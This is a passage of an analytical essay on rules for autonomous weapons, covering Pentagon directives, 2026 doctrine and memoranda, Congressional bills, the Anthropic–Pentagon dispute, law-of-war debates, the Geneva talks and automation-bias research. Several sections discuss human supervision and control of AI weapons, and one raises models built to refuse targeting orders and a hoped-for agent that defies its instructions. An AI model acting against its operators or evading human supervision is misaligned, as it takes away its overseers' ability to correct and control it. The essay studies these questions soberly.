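Autonomous weapons outside the exceptions need approval twice. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development begins. Before troops receive it, the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment and the vice chairman must approve it again. They check, among other things, that the weapon allows for human judgment, that lawyers have reviewed it and that someone will monitor how it performs.

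A substantial change in the software, the mission, the targets, the surroundings or the enemy's expected countermeasures requires a new review if it takes the weapon beyond the original approval. This is a sensible answer to the problem of the front line and the town, because officials who had approved the classifier for one would have to consider the other separately. They should first ask what share of the people present are fighters. A new review is a slower answer to an enemy who learns to gather in cemeteries, because he could change his habits in an afternoon.

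The review is also where the directive comes closest to addressing how a machine decides. Before development, the officials must verify that the weapon's design and the plan for using it together account for the risks to anyone or anything that is not a target. The directive lists the weapon's "target selection and engagement logic" as an example of what to consider. Someone must therefore examine how the software picks targets, but only for whether it endangers others, and a crude logic can pass if the plan confines the weapon to places where it would not endanger them. Another clause requires technology that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. That would help a commander anticipate the weapon's mistakes, though an explanation does not have to describe anything a person would have thought.

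In cases of urgent military need, any of the senior officials involved may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. The weapon must still be tested, allow for human judgment, and stop or ask for operator input at its limits, but a waiver removes the main occasion on which senior people outside the program check that these requirements have been met.

### The 2026 targeting doctrine

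In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its doctrine on joint targeting, the official procedures American forces use to decide what to attack. It did not announce or publish the document. Bloomberg obtained it and described it in June, in a story NDTV ran as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", in which a person initiates actions. It forecasts a shift toward "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

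The document also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, says automation does not replace human thinking, and leaves commanders responsible for what happens in their area. It acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the changes came from a multiyear review and pointed to new material on reducing civilian harm.

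The chapter is a forecast and binds no one, but it matters because doctrine shapes how officers train and what they ask manufacturers to build. A person who monitored attacks instead of initiating them would be on the loop rather than in it. The human-likeness standard would permit that change, but it would forbid "completely autonomous systems" unless they decided as an operator would. Bloomberg's account of the doctrine does not include that condition.

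### The June 2026 memorandum

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which covers AI across the military and intelligence agencies. It required the defense secretary, whom the administration calls the secretary of war, to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by September 3, with a review every year after that. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest one available outside the Pentagon. The Pentagon could have issued an update without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

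The memorandum gives some idea of what a new version of the directive would have to contain. AI must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and must respect the chain of command. Controllable means that people can monitor a system and its results and correct it as needed. The memorandum does not specify that they must be able to do so before a strike, so a commander who grounds a type of drone after a week of poor results might be exercising control in this sense. The memorandum criticizes America's competitors for neglecting "appropriate human oversight", but its own requirements do not include the directive's phrase about human judgment. The Pentagon may still keep the phrase, since the order is to update the directive to make it consistent with the memorandum, and the phrase seems consistent enough.

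Steerability concerns how a machine decides more than anything in the directive does. The memorandum defines it as the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior" to pursue a given set of objectives. A developer who could do this would have some influence over how a weapon reasons as well as what it does. But the weapon's owners could choose any objectives, and a perfectly steerable machine could still reason unlike any human. Leveringhaus hopes for almost the reverse of a steerable machine, an agent that can go against its instructions.

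### What Congress may add

The directive is the Pentagon's own policy, which it can rewrite. Several members of Congress want to put similar rules into law. The proposal that has gone furthest is the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), which Democratic Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced on June 8. Within days, the Republican-led Armed Services Committee put much of it into its draft of the annual defense bill.

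The committee's text would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and specify more of what it requires, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise the weapons and intervene or stop them, and the weapons would need fail-safes that enable manual control. The Pentagon would also have to record failures and near misses in a central repository. At the same time, the text directs the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI.

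It would also require weapons to keep records of their target selection data and logic. Of the American rules and proposals described here, this one comes closest to addressing how a machine decides. If a drone shot the goatherd, investigators could see what its sensors had picked up and perhaps which features had led it to classify him as a fighter. They could then alter the scene in simulation to find out what had made the difference. But the requirement covers only record-keeping, so a weapon that chose targets for bizarre reasons would comply as long as those reasons were recorded. It is also unclear what would count as the "logic" of a system that learned from examples. A log of confidence scores would be easy to keep but would explain very little about why the system chose a target.

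The Coons–Reed bill defines levels of human judgment by the risk to human life if a weapon fails. At Level 1 the risk is little or none, and at Level 2 it is moderate or high. The definition does not specify how much judgment a person must exercise at either level, although the term seems to imply that it would.

One of the bill's exceptions is more important. The bill normally requires personnel to monitor AI-enabled autonomous weapons consistently and to have a means of deactivating them. The defense secretary can exempt a weapon that nobody continuously monitors from these requirements if, after a full review, the secretary finds it "safer and more reliable for the intended use" than supervised alternatives that have passed the same review. The secretary must notify the congressional defense committees, any one of which can block the exemption by objecting within 30 days.

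Like the human-likeness standard, the bill requires supervision unless a machine meets some condition. The bill's condition is based on comparing results, as a defender of the outcome standard would choose. The machine that wrongly fires in two encounters out of a thousand could qualify however strange its errors were, and a machine that imitated an operator perfectly would qualify only if it was also safer than the supervised weapon.

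The exception has problems even for people who judge weapons by results. Where the enemy jams every radio link, there may be no supervised weapon that works, and the bill does not specify what an unsupervised weapon would then be compared with. As drafted, the exception also removes the duty to repeat the review every three years and the testing duties that apply only to weapons under the bill's general policy. Unsupervised weapons need that continued testing more than others do, because no operator would notice when they start to go wrong.

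The House Armed Services Committee's bill would have the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This would fill a gap. The directive does not cover software that draws up lists of targets for a person to approve, because that software is not a weapon, but it may influence who dies more than a missile's guidance system does.

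None of this was law by early December 2026. The Senate committee approved its bill on June 10 by 18 votes to 9. House members voted down the terms for debating their own version, and on July 13 they let that vote stand, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). In November negotiators were still working on a final text, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*. They may drop or rewrite any of these provisions.

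### Who does the checking

A policy that relies on judgment before the battle needs people to make those judgments. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined how the Pentagon carries out its policy on responsible AI. The directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with that policy, so how well the Pentagon carries it out affects weapons as well as office software.

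Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) summarizes the findings, published on October 14. The division responsible had filled three of its 10 authorized posts as of February 2026, and officials did not expect to fill the rest during a reorganization. Of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI, 29 were incomplete in April. The council meant to help different parts of the Pentagon solve shared problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

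GAO also surveyed 10 officials, each working on a different AI project, including tools for identifying targets and processing surveillance. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. The survey covered only 10 of more than 300 projects, some of the 10 were at an early stage, and the answers do not show that an unsafe weapon has reached the troops. But senior officials must verify that there is a plan for monitoring before they approve an autonomous weapon, and it is worrying if the people building such systems do not know whether there is one.

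Weapons testing may be getting weaker too. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut funding for its operational testing office by two thirds. The directive gives that office a large role in deciding whether weapons are ready, and the Senate text would expand that role.

Meanwhile the department is trying to acquire these weapons faster. On September 30 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a November 30 memo sets October 1, 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating and lets the secretary delegate existing authorities if Congress does not pass the necessary laws. Congress may not pass them, since support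 in the defense bill looked doubtful in early December.

More weapons and fewer people to check them would be bad for any policy, but worse for this one because human judgment may come only before a weapon is used, and that judgment then relies mostly on the tests. A sailor who watches each engagement can at least catch problems that poor testing missed.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies that supply AI can set their own limits. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, provides AI tools for the Pentagon's classified networks, and the military has used them in operations against Iran. In February 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over several issues, including the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

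Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, maintained that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons, and the company insisted that humans should make the final decision to use force. Amodei's objection would no longer apply to a future model that passed the right tests, but such a model would not satisfy someone who thinks a human should make the final decision for its own sake. If Anthropic wants humans to make that decision only because current models are unreliable, its position is a cautious form of the outcome standard. Otherwise, it has something in common with Asaro's rule that people should review every use of lethal force.

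The Pentagon argued that it should be free to use what it buys for any lawful purpose. Its January 2026 AI strategy called for models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications, according to GAO's October report, *Artificial Intelligence*. In a speech that January, Hegseth argued that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", alignment being the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.

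The department has a serious argument for its position. Elected officials and the officers under them, unlike companies, answer for how the country fights. If each supplier wrote its own rules of war, soldiers could be allowed to use a tool in one operation but not in the next, for reasons no voter had approved. The government also has its own reviews, so a supplier's ban can look like a less accountable duplicate of them.

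Anthropic's side has a good answer to the last point. No American statute forbids fully autonomous weapons, so what counts as a lawful use depends largely on the law of war and on a directive that the Pentagon writes and can rewrite or partly waive. Anthropic may also know better than the Pentagon how its model fails. An engineer who thinks a bridge will not bear tanks has reason to object even if driving tanks across it is legal. This is a reason for the Pentagon to listen to its suppliers, but it does not settle who should decide when they disagree.

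Some of the dispute may be over wording. The directive has no category called "fully autonomous weapons." If the phrase covered everything the Pentagon calls autonomous, a ban would include supervised missile defenses like the Phalanx. Anthropic presumably meant weapons that attack with no human involved, but a contract would need to define the phrase that way and specify whether it covers a targeting tool that supplies data to such a weapon.

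NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system on which American forces depend or prevent its use. This rule clearly bars a supplier from keeping the power to cut off a weapon in the middle of a war. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year.

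It is less clear what happens if the supplier builds its limit into the model, so that the software declines to pick human targets. The memorandum mentions the government's "knowledge and approval" but does not make clear whether approval would excuse a model that refuses or only one that the company has modified. American procurement policy is at best neutral about machines that can refuse orders.

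The dispute also led to court cases in California and Washington. They concern how the government may treat a supplier that rejects its terms, so no ruling in them can establish whether a model is reliable enough to choose targets. The contract terms do not depend on how the model decides. Anthropic's condition concerned how people use Claude and whether a human is present at the end, and the Pentagon's concerned whether that use is lawful. Under either condition, a model would benefit from deciding exactly as a careful officer does only so far as this made it more reliable.

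## What the law of war and the Geneva talks require

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, so it matters whether the law of war already requires a human to choose targets. No treaty explicitly says so. The dispute is mostly about Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which places duties of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The diplomats who drafted it in the 1970s assumed these would be people. The United States and Türkiye never joined the Protocol, but lawyers widely regard the duty to verify targets as customary law, which also binds states outside the treaty.

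### Whether a person must make the legal assessment

The ICRC holds that because the duties in the law of war bind people, people must make the legal assessment. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) sets out this view before arguing against it. The ICRC accepts that machines can carry out technical tasks but thinks only a person may determine whether an attack is lawful, including whether the target is a military objective. That judgment can depend on context and values, and a weapon carries only a general description of its targets. Some lawyers add that the Protocol's wording implies a human mind, since it includes a rule for cases of doubt and a machine does not doubt.

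On the other reading, only compliance matters. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not require a human to perform it. He thinks autonomous weapons may one day do the analysis as well as people, or better. He also points out that states at the Geneva talks had never acknowledged a legal requirement for human involvement in selecting targets. The lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argued in 2013 that autonomous weapons were not unlawful in themselves, though particular uses of them could be.

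Both sides agree that the duties fall on people, who remain responsible whatever tools they use. They disagree about whether people must carry out the duties themselves. A taxpayer must file an accurate return, but she can let software do the sums and is still liable if they are wrong. A judge must decide a case herself, even if a program would reach the same verdict. The duty to verify targets looks more like the taxpayer's, because it requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to find out whether a target is lawful. The duty to weigh civilian deaths against military gain looks more like the judge's.

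The argument from doubt is weaker than it seems. Sari replies that a machine follows the rule in doubtful cases if it holds fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level. Whether that level is high enough is a design question.

### Verifying a target in four stages

The duty to verify concerns the particular thing a weapon is about to hit. Mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets, but someone or something must still establish that the object ahead is a rocket launcher and not a lorry. Sari divides this work into four stages and asks who performs each one for two kinds of weapon.

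One is the Harpy, and the other is modelled on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that recognizes targets from camera images. An operator normally assigns each bomb a target, but Sari supposes that an army sends such a weapon to search an area for mobile air defenses and self-propelled guns whose positions are unknown.

| Stage | Harpy | Weapon modelled on the SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|
| **Gathering information** | The weapon detects radar signals in its search area | The weapon searches the area with its camera |
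| **Assessing how reliable it is** | People set the required confidence, and the weapon checks whether a signal reaches it | The same, but the weapon compares images with features it has learned |
| **Deciding what is legally a target** | People, before launch | People, before launch, for each category of target |
| **Confirming that this object is one** | The weapon | The weapon, which also ranks several candidates and tracks the one it chooses |

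In both cases people decide beforehand what kind of thing is a lawful target, and the machine finds the individual target. This is easier for the Harpy because it detects a hostile radar's signal, which is what puts an object in the target category. The features that the other weapon has learned are only proxies for being an artillery piece, and a tractor towing a long pipe might share them. A weapon that kept adjusting its own target profiles during a mission would also be redoing part of the legal judgment about what counts as a lawful target.

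According to Sari, the law requires human involvement if people could feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine, other things being equal. But if waiting for a person would eliminate nearly all the military advantage, Sari thinks an army may delegate all four stages, provided the machine can verify targets beyond the legal threshold of doubt and the military benefit outweighs the likely harm to civilians.

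States set that threshold differently. Norway's manual permits an attack only if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. The town classifier's 28 percent fails even Norway's test. With an independent second check it reached 88 percent, which passes Norway's test, but whether that is reasonable certainty is debatable because it leaves about a one-in-eight chance of killing a civilian.

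Sari thinks these stages put the ICRC in a dilemma. An officer who launches a weapon that will find its own target cannot finish verifying the target, because the weapon has not yet selected one. If the law reserved every part of verification for people, no autonomous weapon could be lawful. Lieblich and Benvenisti accept roughly that conclusion, but the ICRC and most states do not. Sari therefore thinks the ICRC should drop its claim that people may not delegate legal assessments to a machine.

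The ICRC has a better option than Sari allows. It could reserve for people the question of what counts as a lawful target, and let a machine recognize individual examples where little more than recognition remains to be done. That works for a warship or a military radar, which is a lawful target because of what it is, but not for a person whose status depends on what he is doing, or for a bus that carried soldiers this morning and schoolchildren this afternoon. Sari would object that factual and legal questions overlap even in the easy cases. They do to some extent, but the difference between these two kinds of target is large enough to base a rule on.

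### Proportionality and the reasonable commander

Proportionality is harder because there is no formula for how many civilian deaths destroying a radar would justify. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes prosecutor suggested that military advantage and civilian harm should be weighed as a "reasonable military commander" would weigh them. It expected commanders with different backgrounds to disagree sometimes in close cases.

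The proportionality test uses a reasonable commander as its standard, but it applies to the attack, given what the attacker knew, and doesn't require the decision to be reached in any particular way. A commander who ordered a strike on a coin toss would have neglected his duty to take care, yet the strike might still be proportionate. So a machine could satisfy the test by reaching verdicts that a reasonable commander could have reached, even if it didn't evaluate as a person does. This is the least demanding kind of human-likeness. The test's commander is reasonable rather than typical, like the competent operator in the sensible version of the human-likeness standard, and existing law comes closest to that standard here.

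Sari reports near-universal agreement that AI cannot yet make these judgments. The works he cites were published between 2016 and 2024, so they are weak evidence about the best current models. However, a weapon cut off from its headquarters must rely on its onboard computer, which Sari expects to remain far less capable than the systems at headquarters.

A person could instead make the evaluation before launch, as Arkin's table of permitted harm would allow. Suppose an officer sends a weapon to find a radar protecting an airfield that his side plans to raid at noon. He judges that destroying the radar would justify risking two civilian lives. At eleven, headquarters cancels the raid. The radar now matters much less, but the weapon is still permitted to risk two lives to destroy it. The number of people near the radar may also have changed, and a weapon that can count them would detect that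 change but not the drop in the radar's military value.

The ICRC concludes that an advance evaluation is sound only if the attack would be acceptable in all the circumstances the weapon might reasonably meet. In its view, the attack begins when someone activates the weapon, and that person must assess every possible strike throughout the area and period in which the weapon is active. Hardly anyone could do this for a wide area over many hours, so the ICRC wants limits on targets, area and duration.

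Sari thinks this puts the assessment at the wrong moment, since nobody can weigh civilian harm against military advantage before there is a target. The people responsible remain bound after launch and have three ways to comply. The weapon can send its sensor data to a person who makes the judgment, but this is slow and needs a working link. It can make the judgment itself, if it can do so well enough. Or it can break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which makes it less useful but only requires it to detect them.

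The last option, a weapon that never accepts a risk to civilians, seems the most practical for now. A reasonable commander would sometimes accept such a risk for a large enough military gain, but the law does not require this. The rule on proportionality sets a maximum for civilian harm, so an unsupervised weapon can comply by being more cautious than a person, without weighing that harm against the military gain.

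Sari and the ICRC differ less in practice than in theory. Both would hold that an officer still has legal duties after launching a weapon over a city.

### From "meaningful human control" to "control and human judgment"

Since existing law is open to both readings, many states want a new agreement. The phrase "meaningful human control", which the British campaign group Article 36 popularized in 2013, dominated the early debate. It was meant to exclude an operator who approves whatever appears on a screen. It also appealed to diplomats because it was hard to oppose. But it left open how much information, time and power to intervene a person needs.

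Campaigners still call for "meaningful human control", but the Geneva text does not use that phrase. The Group of Governmental Experts (CCW GGE on LAWS), which discusses these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement. By December 2025 its draft, the *Rolling Text* (2025), referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In that version the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, who revised the draft repeatedly, moved the idea from the part on existing law to the part on rules specific to these weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. Several delegations denied that any such rule existed, so he could hardly have kept it under existing law.

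The June 2026 draft, which Sari quotes, required human judgment and control but said this did not mean constant direct control, and that the appropriate level depended on the setting and the weapon. Sari objects that the draft did not specify which tasks a machine may perform, and that without this the idea is "an empty shell". One clause required "assessment of legal obligations by a human". This could mean that a person must make each legal assessment, as the ICRC would want, or only that a person must be responsible for it.

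At the last session, from August 31 to September 4, delegates argued over changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one meeting, Israel's delegate said the old phrase encouraged people to think it required continuing human control of a weapon in operation. Israel thought people could exercise judgment through a weapon's design, its settings, mission planning and the decision to activate it. Britain argued that armed forces control weapons in many ways, of which direct human control is only one. Greece and Canada preferred the old wording but accepted the new.

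Singapore objected to a suggestion that people should be able to act on their judgment throughout a weapon's operation. Its delegate cited air defense, where threats arrive within seconds and nobody could intervene meaningfully. The ICRC, the leading advocate of human legal judgment, also accepted that existing law does not necessarily demand direct control of the weapon, and so does not always require a person in or on the loop. The law requires people to control the weapon's *effects* in the circumstances of a specific attack.

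The experts adopted their report by consensus on the night of September 4. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes it as weaker than the July draft and blames Russia and the United States, among others. The final version still affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgment, and it restricts weapons that cannot comply. It no longer mentions ethical considerations or the design and development of weapons. It also drops the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Those four terms were the closest the draft came to regulating how a machine decides, although a weapon could be predictable and explainable without deciding as a person would.

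The new wording allows opposite interpretations. A United Nations transcript shows that on the last day Türkiye stated for the record that "control and human judgment" created no legal standard beyond existing law and did not require constant direct control. The ICRC had also said that control over effects was nothing new, but it meant that existing law is already demanding. Agreement on these terms gives a commander little guidance about what to do differently.

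The chair of the Geneva talks recorded that the definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do, whatever its main function or its designers' purpose. Anduril's Altius drone, which can count as semi-autonomous under the American directive, would therefore seem to be autonomous under the Geneva definition.

### What the Red Cross would prohibit

The ICRC wants a treaty to go beyond existing law. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supported the July draft as a basis for negotiations, including its ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. It proposed two additions:

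- A ban "in all circumstances" on autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people.
- A limit on the remaining autonomous weapons, which could attack only military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Earlier drafts had included this limit.

The ICRC has ethical objections to machines that kill people, but the paper relies mainly on practical ones. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not be likely to hit someone protected, such as a wounded or surrendering soldier. Police might also adopt the weapons, although human rights law permits police to use force only as a last resort. Armed groups or criminals might acquire them too.

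The limit on objects addresses the problem that an object's status can change with its use. In the paper's example, a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers may be a lawful target when someone launches the weapon and an ordinary bus again when the weapon arrives. A tank rarely becomes civilian in that time. The limit wouldn't ensure that an attack is proportionate, because a family could still be sheltering beside the tank.

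### No exception for a machine that decides as a person would

None of these texts allows human-like decisions to replace human control. The experts' requirement of control and human judgment has no exception for machines that decide well or as a human would. The ICRC's proposed ban on using autonomous weapons to attack people has no such exception either, so it would cover a machine that always spared the goatherd and could explain why.

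Jensen and Sari leave more room for such a machine. On their reading, a weapon qualifies by meeting the legal standard, even if it decides in a way entirely unlike a person's. Resemblance to a human operator would help only as evidence that the weapon will make lawful choices.

The Geneva texts are also more permissive than the human-likeness standard in that they don't always require a person who can approve or stop each engagement. The Harpy, which the human-likeness standard forbids, could comply with the experts' text, and even with the ICRC's additions, if the people launching it limited its effects well enough.

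### The November 2026 conference

The experts could only make recommendations. The Convention's Review Conference, which met in Geneva from November 16 to 20, 2026, was to decide what to do with their text. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of the year. The ICRC and a growing number of states wanted at least a mandate to negotiate one.

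Support had grown quickly. In early September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favor of negotiations, including 70 parties to the Convention, a majority of its members. During the conference, more than 95 countries supported a treaty, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots. In October, 163 states had backed a resolution in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, calling for negotiations on an instrument. The resolution is not binding, and "instrument" is a broader term than "treaty", which may partly explain why more states backed the resolution than supported a treaty.

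The Convention works by consensus, so a few states can block what most members want. The United States and Russia reportedly opposed an immediate mandate for binding rules. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript records Russia's position at a preparatory meeting in September. The Russian delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions and thought these weapons could reduce harm to civilians. He called human control important but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. Türkiye had also said that the experts' work should not become a step toward a binding agreement. Austria warned at the same preparatory meeting that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would settle nothing.

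The conference ended early on November 21 with a compromise. The experts have two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument, and in 2028 they will recommend whether it should be legally binding. Anews reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity. The new mandate goes further than the earlier one to discuss "elements", but the states that opposed a treaty in November can do so again in 2028.

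Supporters of a treaty could move the negotiations to the General Assembly, an option that Stop Killer Robots raised before the conference, according to a later Anews report. The Assembly can act by majority vote, so no single state could block the talks there. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and some of the states building the weapons would be among the most reluctant to join. Neither the United States nor Russia has joined the ban on antipersonnel mines, which also came from negotiations outside the Convention.

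## Whether a human supervisor supplies human judgment

Diplomats in Geneva could leave open what human control and judgment require, but the human-likeness standard depends on the answer. The standard lets a machine that decides very differently from a person choose its own targets, provided that someone can approve or stop each engagement as it happens. This default is safe only if that person would catch the machine's mistakes.

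Approval and veto fail in different ways because a strike that needs approval stops if the person does nothing, while one subject to a veto goes ahead. Psychologists who study automation bias draw a similar distinction between errors of commission, in which people act on bad advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm.

### Experiments on approval

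For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether a pictured airplane belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they judged ten partly hidden planes, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

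Participants changed their answer 23 percent of the time. Their willingness to follow the algorithm depended on how much they knew about AI, and a little knowledge seems to make people more trusting. The estimated chance of switching was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a little more, and 16 percent for those with the most.

Switching was not always a mistake, because some of the advice was right. The participants also had good reason to want help, since in practice they identified an average of 2.65 planes out of five, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing.

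*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point did the same task, and their answers were compared with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers in 6.5 percent of trials and the civilians in 11.6 percent. (A summary table in the paper gives 14 and 23 percent, apparently counted differently, but the ratio is similar.) The cadets also rightly paid attention to how well the adviser had been tested. They switched in 8.5 percent of trials when it had undergone extensive testing and 4.6 percent when it had not, and whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm made almost no difference. The civilians switched about equally often whether or not the adviser was well tested. In the easier rounds, where participants could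 check the plane against a guide, civilians still followed the algorithm's wrong advice in 9 percent of trials.

West Point teaches its cadets about AI, which may explain the difference between them and the civilians, though Kahn and colleagues concede that they cannot prove it. The cadets also had less reason to take advice because they were much better at the task, getting 77 percent correct during practice compared with the civilians' 52 percent.

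The experiment also gave participants better conditions for judgment than most approval screens would. They committed to an answer before they saw the recommendation, and in the easier rounds the picture contained everything they needed. An operator at Sharkey's third level of control sees the machine's proposal first and may have no other view of the target. The cadets' results are good evidence of how future officers will handle advice, but weaker evidence of how someone will judge the ninetieth target they are asked to confirm in a shift.

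Supervision may also get worse as machines become more reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This is awkward for the human-likeness standard because an operator gets the least practice at catching mistakes when the machine rarely makes any. If the machine also decides very differently from a human, the operator may never think to look for the mistakes it does make.

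People can also be wrong to overrule a machine. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The best-known claim about hasty approval concerns Lavender, software that the Israeli military used to identify suspected militants in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call reported, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that early in the war operators spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked before authorizing a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers said the army knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. The Israeli military replied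 that Lavender was only a database for cross-referencing intelligence, that it used no AI system to predict whether someone was a terrorist, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues think the reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. They attribute what happened to the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept, relying on later reporting by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin.

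Their explanation does not remove the problem. Commanders who accept a known error rate have exercised judgment, but about a whole category of people, much as an officer does when launching a Harpy. And if operators really checked only whether the target was a man, spending longer on each check would hardly have helped, because nearly every man the software marked by mistake would still have passed.

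### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children (The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). Officials told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's investigation had been almost complete for months, but as of November 26 the Pentagon had still not released the findings (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Most of what the public knows therefore comes from anonymous officials.

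The basic error was fairly clearly in the American databases, which still listed the school's site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The land had once been part of a military compound, but according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, satellite images had for years shown walls, separate entrances and a playground. An analyst noticed some of these changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

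The role of AI is much less clear. Planners used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps find and rank targets. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* relays Bloomberg's report that some staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence, which would be an error of omission. Palantir responded that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. The officials also blamed cuts to civilian-protection staff and an order for an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to finalize targets.

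Anthropic's Claude worked with Maven, but accounts of what it did differ. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helped identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. Nobody has published evidence that an AI system proposed the school as a target or decided to attack it. The American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that humans made the final decisions.

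The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that three sources told CNN the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that officials bypassed them for "expediency". This account makes the human role look worse, and it is hard to reconcile with staff who were waiting for software to warn them, unless different people or systems were involved. If the CNN account is right, officials were prompted to check the intelligence again and chose not to, which is not automation bias.

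On any of these accounts, human approval did not save the school. Whoever approved the strike probably saw a record that listed the site as a military facility, which would have made the decision look easy. To decide correctly, that person needed the analyst's note or a recent photograph, and a reason to look for them.

One check that same spring did work, though only just. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that American forces had prepared to act against a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst had put intelligence about the cargo into a chatbot, which misidentified the material, and had then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Aircraft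 were already in the air when officials found the error, which they caught because they checked the report's source as well as its conclusion. They also had time to check, because boarding a ship takes much longer to prepare than approving one more entry on a list of targets.

### The Patriot and the veto

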